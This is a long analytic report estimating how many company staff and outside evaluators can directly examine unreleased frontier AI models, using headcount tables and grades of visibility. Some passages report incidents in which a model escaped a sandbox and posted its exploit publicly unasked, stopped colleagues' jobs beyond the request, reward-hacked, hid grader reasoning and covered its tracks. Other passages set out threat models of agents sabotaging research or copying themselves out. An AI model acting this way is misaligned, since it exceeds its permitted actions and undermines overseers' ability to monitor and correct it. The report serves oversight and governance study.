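# How many people can see the risks of frontier AI models before release, and why the number matters

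## What direct visibility means and why the number of observers matters

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a company usually works with a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, some of the company's staff and a few people outside it can find out how the model misbehaves and whether it has dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as finding serious software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Everyone else has to wait for a summary of what they found.

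Direct visibility means being able to test an unreleased model, or to read the raw evidence about it, instead of relying on a summary. An insider is an employee or director of the company that develops the model. An outside observer is someone who has direct visibility before release but is not employed by the developer. No official count of either group exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior those employees are, which suggests that these figures are not already public.

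The number of observers matters because no one else can spot a model's dangers before release. After release, users complain about the model, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whether or not the developer cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that use inside the company produces no such signals. Regulators also cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist. If the people with direct visibility miss a danger, or notice it and keep quiet, outsiders have no other way to learn of it.

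### One model from training to release

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described the model's history before then in unusual detail. The main source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can check only parts of it.

During training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model. It also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which testers use to find out what the model could do if it never refused. The evidence at this stage is the training records, which consist of the tasks, the model's attempts at them, the scores, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer). These records normally stay with the staff who run and study the training. Automated tools screened a significant fraction of them and found some reward hacking, where a model exploits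 the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Staff could not tell how that would carry over to real work. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity also found a few episodes in which it was working out how a grader would score it but wrote none of this in its reasoning, so someone with every transcript but no access to the internals would have missed it.

Anthropic previously gave employees a model snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors that the company added a 24-hour check before wide internal use. During the check, only a small group had access to the model. Staff from alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), interpretability (the study of their internals) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real prompts from the company's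 coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it refused. The testers held the evidence, which consisted of test outputs and transcripts, and condensed it into a single recommendation. Research leadership reviewed that recommendation, and the model was released to staff on 24 February.

Internal deployment came next. This is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. It produces usage logs, complaints from colleagues and incident reports, which reach the monitoring and safety teams first. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one exercise, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, and then posted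 details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone else's similar jobs.

The 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviours. One of several reasons Anthropic gave was that limiting the model to a small group had also kept it from the variety of situations that arise in ordinary use. The company also admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

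Subject experts wrote up their findings for the release decision, colleagues commented on them, and the material went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under Anthropic's safety policy. Outside groups, including government organisations, also had access to the model for pre-deployment evaluation, which tests capabilities and behaviour before public release. Anthropic published the system card but did not release the model generally, instead giving it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

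Six weeks passed between 24 February and the announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks or months of internal use as normal at frontier companies. OpenAI has had an experience much like Anthropic's. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks had produced failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access for some staff. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI credited internal mathematical work with the model for leading to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

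### Why release is a poor place to start

The argument against making release the deadline for safety checks goes back to January 2025, when METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR first points out that engineers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main risk falls on the customer. Release would be the right deadline for AI too if its main risk fell on the customer.

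METR gave three reasons to think it is not. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a test just before release does little to prevent that. Employees can misuse a model the public has never heard of. And a model working as an agent inside the company might pursue goals nobody intended, sabotage research or copy itself outside the company, possibly while still in training. Theft is the hardest of these risks to end, because a company can stop internal use by switching the model off, but the weights remain worth stealing.

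METR considered pre-deployment evaluation probably necessary but certainly insufficient. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next models could do, and to publish how they make such decisions. It also conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft, because fewer people know it exists.

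In early 2025 much of this was hypothetical. The part about misbehaving agents has since gained the most support. Besides the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* mentions disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that models had got into real organisations during evaluations. Even a test can therefore affect people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI now accepts the general point, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. None of this amounts to the catastrophe METR had in mind. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had used unwanted means to try to finish the tasks people gave it, and found no sign of a hidden goal.

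Three months after METR's essay, the evaluator Apollo Research published a much longer treatment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). The paper considers who might have access to a model that exists only inside a company. It describes three possible groups: the whole company, perhaps with contractors; selected teams; or a handful of leaders, in the extreme case the chief executive alone. A smaller group means fewer people who could misuse the model, but also fewer who could object to what the others are doing with it. Under strict confidentiality agreements, perhaps nobody in the group could tell an outsider.

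Stix and colleagues also expected internal versions to run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Safeguards often cost some capability, and a company has less reputation at stake when the user is its own engineer. They were frank that this was partly speculation, because companies had published so little. Their most awkward argument for any rule that begins at release concerns incentives. A company whose model can do the work of its own researchers may earn more by keeping the model than by selling access to it, and then release never comes. (Their definition of internal deployment covers only systems that a company keeps exclusively for itself. Charnock and colleagues reject that limit, since it leaves out a model that is on sale and at the same time helps to train its successor. The wider meaning suits a count of observers better.)

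California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. As Kwon and Casper observe, it does not require them to share the underlying evaluation data, whereas American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Progress inside the companies has also been uneven. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards. METR had asked roughly the same of all developers eighteen months earlier.

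### Four grades of visibility

"Able to see the risks" can mean several things, and an estimate is hard to use unless it specifies which. The following chapters distinguish four grades of visibility. The right-hand column shows who had each one in the case of Mythos Preview, as far as Anthropic's documents show.

| Grade | What the person can do | Who held it for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the model | Staff across Anthropic from 24 February; some outside pilot users; from April, partner organisations |
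| 2 | Run tests or read raw transcripts | The 24-hour testing group; alignment, interpretability and security staff; outside evaluators, for their own tests |
| 3 | Read unredacted risk findings | The internal Stress-Testing Team; technical employees more broadly; some external reviewers |
| 4 | See enough across teams to judge the overall risk | The Responsible Scaling Officer; probably research leadership and a few others |

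Grade 1 visibility is the easiest to count and to overrate. Anthropic found clear cases of the model covering its tracks in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, someone who read a thousand transcripts would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a case. An employee can therefore use a model all day for months and honestly report that it behaves well. The people who discover this behaviour are those with grade 2 visibility, who search the logs or design tests to provoke it.

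Grade 3 concerns documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, has passages blacked out, some because they might help someone misuse the model and some for commercial reasons. Anthropic made the full text available to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees generally, and promised it to some external reviewers. The grades therefore do not nest. An Anthropic engineer who has never tested the model for safety may read the full findings, while an outside evaluator who spent weeks testing it may see only the public version. At a company that shares its findings freely, grade 3 could well be larger than grade 2.

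The same document is a useful guide to grade 4, because in it Anthropic splits its risk estimate into two parts. The first is the chance that the model attempts something harmful, judged from behavioural audits, training data, internal use and experience with earlier models. The second is the chance that an attempt would succeed, which depends on how well the company's monitoring and security work. A researcher who knows everything about the model's tendencies but almost nothing about the security systems cannot judge the overall risk. OpenAI's inputs are at least as scattered. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

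Outsiders have occasionally come close to grade 4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could then weigh what the agents could do against the safeguards around them. It did this on a fixed date, without waiting for any company to release a model.

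Adding the grades together inflates the total, because one person may hold several. A head of alignment who uses the model, tests it, reads the full findings and advises on release would be counted four times. Two estimates for the same model, one in the thousands and one in the dozens, could both be right if the first is a count of users and the second is a count of people able to judge the whole. The grade 4 count will always be the least precise, because it depends on what one considers "enough".

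### The "few hundred people" of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, gave a related estimate in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 about how soon AI would match and then overtake human researchers. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), listed among its takeaways that "perhaps a few hundred people" in the world realised what was coming. Aschenbrenner placed most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs.

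This counts people who held a belief. It would exclude an engineer who had daily access to an unreleased model but expected slow progress, and it could include a well-read investor with no access. It included Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI and started a hedge fund. A representative later told Goldman (2025), for the *Fortune* profile *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, that the essay's discussion of AI trends was based on public information. If so, this awareness did not require direct visibility.

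Critics objected to the picture of an enlightened few in a sleeping world as much as to the number. That picture treats anyone who disagrees as not yet awake, which makes it easy to dismiss their objections without answering them. Axios noted that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and that his expectations were a minority view in the industry at the time. An article in Lawfare argued that the forecast depended on several leaps of faith. If so, "awareness" was too strong a word for sharing it. A governance expert told Goldman that the essay had mostly packaged what was already common wisdom inside the frontier labs. That suggests a real difference in outlook between the labs and everyone else, though not necessarily because the labs had secret evidence.

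Some of the forecasts have held up. A May 2026 retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), found the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. But the few hundred are people who believed in the trend, and even if they were right, their number should not be cited as an estimate of how many people can examine an unreleased model.

The number of observers is worth estimating properly because having only a few could do harm in three ways. They could miss dangers because they lack time, variety or the right expertise, as happened in the 24-hour check. Insiders could fall into groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress doubts because they value agreement. Outside observers could succumb to capture, in which their judgement shifts towards the interests of the developer they oversee, because the developer can refuse them access next time.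 A low count does not prove that any of these problems exists. Ten independent testers with enough time might well find more dangers than a thousand employees who only use the model to write code.

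## Counting the people inside the companies

AI companies publish almost nothing about who can see their unreleased models, but their total headcounts tend to become public. An estimate of insiders therefore starts with total staff and narrows to technical staff, then to the people allowed to use the model, then to those who test it or read the findings, and finally to the executives and directors who decide what to do with it. Only the total headcount is firm, since each later step needs a fraction that the estimator has to choose and defend.

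As with the grades of visibility, a smaller group is not always part of a larger one. For example, a director with a say in a model's release may never have used it, even if salespeople use it every day. Estimating each group directly from the total is safer, where possible, than multiplying a long chain of fractions, because an early error in the chain would carry through to the end.

### Total staff

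The best headcount is Anthropic's, because the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to file a document like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before such a sale, and the company can be liable for false statements in it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

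A rough check against revenue supports that headcount. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over twelve months, which implies total revenue of about $35 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. That leaves about $1.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is plausible for a company that took in $1.2 billion in the first half of that year. The headcount will soon be out of date, though. Anthropic added about 200 people a month on average over those 21 months, and at that pace it would have had about 5,700 by the start of December.

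OpenAI's headcount is harder to establish. In March, the company reportedly had about 4,500 staff and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). The Information's organisation chart of OpenAI, last updated on 16 July, still gives roughly 4,500. With steady hiring, OpenAI would have had about 5,900 by then. Either hiring fell well behind the plan or The Information updated the chart without changing the number. So 4,500 is a sensible low value and 8,000 a sensible high one, but any figure in between is a guess.

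The headcount at xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is hard to interpret because it includes data annotators, who label and explain the material that Grok learns from. Elon Musk told staff in February 2026 that the company had over 1,000 employees, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*. Annotators have been xAI's largest team. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* describes an earlier round of cuts in which their main chat channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 in a single evening. They may well have made up much of the workforce at the time. An annotator might look at raw model answers all day, but only at the ones in the queue, and nobody has asked them whether the model is dangerous.

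Other companies mostly outsource labelling or hire for it less visibly, so the same job can count as an insider's at xAI and a contractor's elsewhere. Listing labellers separately keeps this difference from affecting the comparison.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are parts of much larger companies. Alphabet and Meta publish company-wide headcounts, and most of those employees don't work on frontier models, so the table's values for both labs are assumptions. The DeepMind range is wide enough to include headcounts like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Meta's is set lower. Readers with better figures can substitute them.

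| Company | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 | Reported for 30 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Low reported; high is a reported target; middle assumed |
| Google DeepMind | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Assumed |
| Meta's AI lab | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Assumed |
| xAI | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Low reported in February 2026; the rest assumed |
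| Total | 16,800 | 21,800 | 27,300 | |

### From all staff to technical staff

None of these companies says how its staff divide between research, engineering, sales and other work, but job advertisements give some indication. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Research accounted for only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

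Researchers probably make up more than 12% of Anthropic's current staff, so multiplying 5,300 by 12% to get 636 researchers is likely to give too low a number. The 12% comes from job advertisements, which describe the people a company wants next. Anthropic began as a research lab and is now building a sales force, so it will advertise for far more salespeople, proportionally, than it already employs. The gap between the advertised and current research shares must be closing as the new people arrive. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one listing may produce one hire, ten or none.

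Job titles can also be misleading. Both companies are hiring "forward deployed engineers" and "solutions architects", who help customers fit AI into their businesses. Denain and Hutcheson count these roles as sales-related, and at OpenAI they made up 17% of openings, more than twice the share for research. A search of a networking site for OpenAI employees with "engineer" in their title would include many people who work mostly at clients' offices.

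A reasonable estimate is that 40% to 65% of Anthropic's staff are technical, or 2,100 to 3,450 people, with half as the middle value. Technical staff here are those in research, engineering and security, excluding customer-facing engineers. The upper figure is based on the older, lower sales share of 17%, with a little under a fifth of the company in law, finance, recruitment, policy and similar work. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the mix of current staff already closely resembles the mix of roles in recent job advertisements.

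### The people who test

The best-known count of safety staff is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), by a researcher outside the companies. It lists 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 600 full-time equivalents at the ones still active. The table has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's superintelligence alignment and safety team, but no entry for xAI. A separate table of policy and governance work adds 10 people each for OpenAI and DeepMind.

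McAleese explained the method in reply to a reader. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work to see who was associated with it, then made "an intuitive guess". For the large labs, McAleese also used research agendas and included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

Readers thought the counts were too low. One was surprised that those for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, and another put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese conceded that the counts for both companies, which had been growing quickly, might be too low. McAleese also said that counting full-time teams misses staff who work on safety some of the time, and that there may be many of them.

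One reader compared McAleese's new dataset with the 2022 version and noticed that nearly all the figures for past years had gone up. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the present count must also be missing people, and the true figure could be 50% to 100% higher. The increase is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because McAleese had changed the model. The old one assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the new one assumes it had its present size from the day it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. That change alone would raise the figures for early years, even if no missing researchers had been found. The new dataset also covers more organisations, which does support the reader's argument. A correction of 50% to 100% is worth trying in an estimate, but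 it is no better established than the original count.

A bigger problem with using this count for direct visibility is that McAleese was measuring a research field. Some of those 40 people at Anthropic may have spent the year on small models or theory and never tested the next frontier model. The definition also excludes many people who do see raw evidence, including security specialists who try to make the model write attacks, biologists who check its answers about pathogens, and staff who investigate misuse.

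Some of the people who train a model build the simulated tasks it practises on. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic recruiting for two such teams, "Environment Scaling" and "Universes". Doing this job well requires looking at what the model did in the task, so these staff probably read more raw transcripts than many safety researchers. They are also well placed to notice reward hacking, since a model that cheats at a task spoils their work. The count depends heavily on whether grade 2 includes them.

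### The people who decide

The people at the top are few enough to name, but it is harder to work out what each of them can see. The Information's chart shows more than 30 people with power at OpenAI, and eight directors. Only one director, the chief executive Sam Altman, appears there as an OpenAI executive. The others include a professor at Carnegie Mellon, a former head of the National Security Agency and the chief executive of an infrastructure investment firm. They count as insiders because the definition covers directors. But a board paper about a model is a summary, and a director who reads one does not have direct visibility, however much authority they have, unless they also ask for the test results or try the model.

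Rank can also understate how closely someone sees the models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman spends most of the working day writing code, according to The Information, so he may have a closer view of them than most people at his level.

Anthropic has a more elaborate separation of power from visibility. According to its S-1, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a single special share. Mowshowitz reads the documents as leaving the founders in charge more or less indefinitely, and able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. These arrangements concern who can replace whom, and the trustees' power to choose directors does not in itself give them a view of any model. The trustees are not employees, and their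 role does not make them directors. For the release of a particular model, the people who matter are the Responsible Scaling Officer and those who supply and challenge the evidence.

One resignation can change a number this small. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026. At least six other researchers and a second co-founder left within a few weeks. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company that month. They must have made up a much larger share of the people who understood the models well than of the total workforce of over 1,000.

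### Secrecy inside the company

Compartmentalisation means limiting knowledge of a project to named people, even within one organisation. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, is a well-documented case. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, trace the project, then known as Q*, back to at least November 2023. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after about ten months of secrecy. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also on it before discussing it in shared office space. A headcount of OpenAI in early 2024 would therefore have included many people who did not know what o1 could do.

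Anthropic's 24-hour limit on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's partial restoration of its long-horizon model were meant to contain a risk rather than to protect commercial secrets, which companies keep for months. They still reduced the number of observers as commercial secrecy does, because most employees could see nothing on the day in question.

Buck, who works on AI safety outside the companies and regularly talks to their researchers, guesses that joining a company as a technical employee would probably close more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Even if that guess is right, engineers may never learn a sizeable part of what the chief executive knows. Employees also see only their own company's secrets. Buck had heard that OpenAI staff wrongly assumed their competitors already knew about the training method behind o1.

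Even people with access to a model may not understand what they have. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it.

Total headcount therefore overstates visibility, and does so enormously for grades 2 and 4. But for grade 1, companies have a strong incentive to widen access, because they build these models partly for their own use and a coding model is of little help if most engineers cannot use it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan has every reason to give a new model to as many of its staff as it safely can. Mythos Preview went from the small testing group to wide internal use in a day.

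When a company lets its staff use an unreleased model widely, the users can also include lawyers, recruiters and account managers, so they can outnumber the engineers. At Google, they might outnumber the whole staff of DeepMind if the company lets engineers elsewhere try an unreleased Gemini model. The same could be true at Meta, and at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

### A worked estimate for Anthropic

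Suppose Anthropic had an unreleased frontier model in internal use on 30 September 2026. To estimate how many people inside the company could see its risks, we can start from the headcount, which is known, but each later step needs at least one assumption.

For grade 1, the low value is a fifth of the company, equal to about 40% of the technical staff at the middle estimate of their number. The high value is the whole company. The middle value of 60% covers all technical staff and one in five of the other employees. Based on the Mythos launch, the figure for a model past its first checks is probably in the upper half of that range.

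Grade 2 takes more arithmetic, and the count here covers only people who test the model or read its transcripts in order to find risks. Start with McAleese's 40 researchers and adjust:

$$N = 40 \times u \times g \times h + o$$

Here *u* corrects for the undercount, *g* is growth since September 2025, *h* is the share of safety researchers who work on the unreleased model, and *o* is the number of other people who test it for risk, such as security and biology specialists. In the low case *u* is 1, *g* is 1.5, *h* is 0.5 and *o* is 20, which gives 50 people. In the middle case the values are 1.5, 2, 0.75 and 60, which gives 150. In the high case they are 2, 3, 1 and 160, which gives 400.

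The growth factors are guesses. They are well below the 5.6-fold rise in total staff since the end of 2024 because they cover a shorter period and much of the recent hiring has been in sales. As a check on the low value of 50, Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments during the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview. With three to five people on each, those would have involved 36 to 60 people. A single day of testing might therefore need about 50 people, and the number involved over several weeks should be higher.

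The number of people in grade 3 depends on how many employees are allowed to read the risk report and how many do. Anthropic made the full text of its Mythos risk report available to technical employees generally, so at most about 3,450 people could have read a similar report in September. Because many may not open a long document about risks that someone else is handling, the low case assumes that 5% of technical staff would read it, and the middle case assumes 20%.

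For grade 4, the low value of 5 covers the Responsible Scaling Officer and a few research leaders. The high value of 40 is based on OpenAI, where The Information's list of powerful people and directors has about that many names. This is surely too high for the number of people who understand the evidence, since such a list will also include executives whose work is commercial. Fifteen is a guess at how many senior people might follow both the model's behaviour and the security around it.

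| Group at Anthropic | Low | Middle | High | Reported or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 | Reported |
| Technical staff | 2,100 | 2,650 | 3,450 | Assumed: 40%, 50%, 65% of employees |
| May use the model (grade 1) | 1,050 | 3,200 | 5,300 | Assumed: 20%, 60%, 100% of employees |
| Test it or read transcripts for risk (grade 2) | 50 | 150 | 400 | McAleese's 40 is a published estimate; all adjustments assumed |
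| Read the unredacted findings (grade 3) | 100 | 530 | 3,450 | Access rule reported for Mythos Preview; readership assumed: 5%, 20%, 100% of technical staff |
| Can judge the overall risk (grade 4) | 5 | 15 | 40 | Assumed |

The low and high columns are more extreme than they look, because the grade 2 count reaches 50 or 400 only if four separate guesses are all wrong in the same direction. Something like 100 to 250 would be a fairer range for everyday use. The counts also don't account for time, so a security engineer who spent one afternoon on the model counts as much as a researcher who spent two months.

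### The industry as a whole

Estimating the total for five companies means extrapolating Anthropic's fractions to firms that may behave quite differently. For technical staff and grade 1, the simplest method is to apply the same percentages to the total headcounts. For grade 2, McAleese's dataset includes 90 people at four companies, 40 of them at Anthropic, so multiplying Anthropic's result by 2.25 gives an estimate for all four. This leaves out xAI, which would probably add only a few people.

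There is no good evidence that the other companies share unredacted findings as widely as Anthropic did. The low and middle values for grade 3 are therefore Anthropic's readers plus only the grade 2 staff at the other companies, assuming that testers can at least read their own company's conclusions. The high value includes every technical employee at every company, assuming that they can all read those conclusions. Grade 4 is Anthropic's figure times five.

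| Group, five companies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 16,800 | 21,800 | 27,300 |
| Technical staff | 6,700 | 10,900 | 17,700 |
| Grade 1 | 3,400 | 13,100 | 27,300 |
| Grade 2 | 110 | 340 | 900 |
| Grade 3 | 170 | 720 | 17,700 |
| Grade 4 | 25 | 75 | 200 |

The middle value for grade 2 rises to about 620 if we assume that every company has the same proportion of testers on its staff as Anthropic does in the middle case. McAleese's figures suggest that the other companies have proportionally fewer, although the figure of 15 for OpenAI looks so low that it may reflect the method more than OpenAI's actual number. The best guess for the industry seems to be between 300 and 600.

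The industry total is several times larger than the number of people who can see the dangers of any one model, because testers at OpenAI have no access to Anthropic's next model, and vice versa. The middle estimate for a single model at Anthropic is about 150 people. The same method would give about 60 at OpenAI and 20 at Meta.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one guess at a time, with the others held at their middle values, shows which one affects the estimate most. For Anthropic's grade 1, moving from the narrowest access rule to the widest multiplies the estimate by five, from about 1,050 people to 5,300. The technical share matters much less, since raising it from 40% to 65% multiplies the number of technical staff by only 1.6.

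In the formula for grade 2, the undercount that McAleese's readers argued about has little effect on the result, which is 120 with no correction and 180 with a doubling. The number of other specialists has a larger effect, taking the total from 110 to 250. The definition of who qualifies matters much more than either. Broadening it to include every researcher who reads transcripts as part of ordinary work, such as those on teams that build training tasks, could raise the count to about 640, more than four times the middle estimate, even if researchers are only 12% of staff.

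The grade 3 estimate varies the most. Anthropic has about 130 people in this grade if 5% of technical staff read the findings, and 2,650 if everyone with permission to read them counts. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from whether the count includes everyone allowed to read the findings or only those who do. A company could settle it by checking how many accounts had opened the file. By comparison, the uncertainty over whether OpenAI has 4,500 or 8,000 employees changes its figures by less than a factor of two.

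## Counting the people outside and grading what they may see

The groups outside the companies that test unreleased models are few enough to list, but not everyone who works for one sees the model. A group with a hundred researchers might assign eight to a particular test, and those eight might get one week and see only the model's answers. A group's headcount is therefore only an upper limit on how many of its people could see a model's risks. An estimate should also account for how many of them worked on the model, how long they had, and how much the developer let them see.

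### The groups with access

METR's website listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leaders, whom it lists separately. It also lists research collaborators and specialist partners, some of whom may work on evaluations, so the count is slightly uncertain. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so some of its researchers have probably looked closely at models from more companies than most people inside those companies have.

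Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government, is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before release, but it also studies subjects such as how AI could influence people and how society might cope with its wide adoption. The staff who do that work may never work with an unreleased model.

The size of Apollo Research is harder to estimate. The estimates below use a range of 15 to 40 technical staff, based only on its being a specialist group and probably closer in size to METR than to AISI.

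Smaller firms test for particular dangers. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Gray Swan attacks models to see whether instructions hidden in a web page or document can hijack them. Anthropic gave another firm, Andon Labs, its own section in an April 2026 system card. Developers also hire individual specialists, such as biologists and hackers, for a few days or weeks at a time. These specialists are the least visible group and possibly the biggest. The total excludes data labellers, as does the count of insiders.

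### The American government's testers

AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

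In May 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That made five companies, not including Meta. The agreements allow testing before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings, so even a full list of the centre's staff would not include everyone who tests models for the American government.

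AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If that ratio holds for technical staff alone, and AISI has between 100 and 130 of them, the American centre has at most 33 to 43. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a ratio of about eight. The ratios differ because ABC News counts only the centre's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

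An agreement to test models is weak evidence that anyone tested a particular one, and it has become harder to find out whether anyone did. In May the Commerce Department removed a page about the three new agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reported. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none from the American centre. The centre may have found little, or its findings may have stayed private.

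An executive order of June 2026 opened a separate route into government by setting up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the order asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. These partners include firms that run critical infrastructure, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details, but the official did not immediately explain how the government would measure or report the results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News,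 2026).

The classified testers are outside observers, perhaps well-placed ones, but any estimate of their number is a guess. Trusted partners are easier to grade. Most would have only grade 1 visibility, and there could be thousands of them, so they need a separate count. Senior officials are in much the same position as company directors. Several White House and Treasury officials had a say in whether Anthropic could keep offering Mythos and Fable, but they may have seen only briefings.

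### How many of METR's staff see one model

METR's published outline of its confidentiality rules, accurate as of 17 February 2026, shows that an evaluator can have far fewer observers than staff. The rules sort information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. Only the researchers directly involved know the most restricted information, such as which developer has given access, when the evaluation will happen and what the model can do.

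When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff then talk about the "playful-panda lab", even when both speakers know which company it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model prompts or read what it writes. They also work in a secret copy of METR's code that nobody else there can open.

If five researchers work on an evaluation, METR's other 20 technical staff cannot see that model directly. If METR is testing a second model at the same time with a team of six, the two teams together have between six and eleven members, depending on how many people are on both. Counting all 25 technical staff for each model would give 50.

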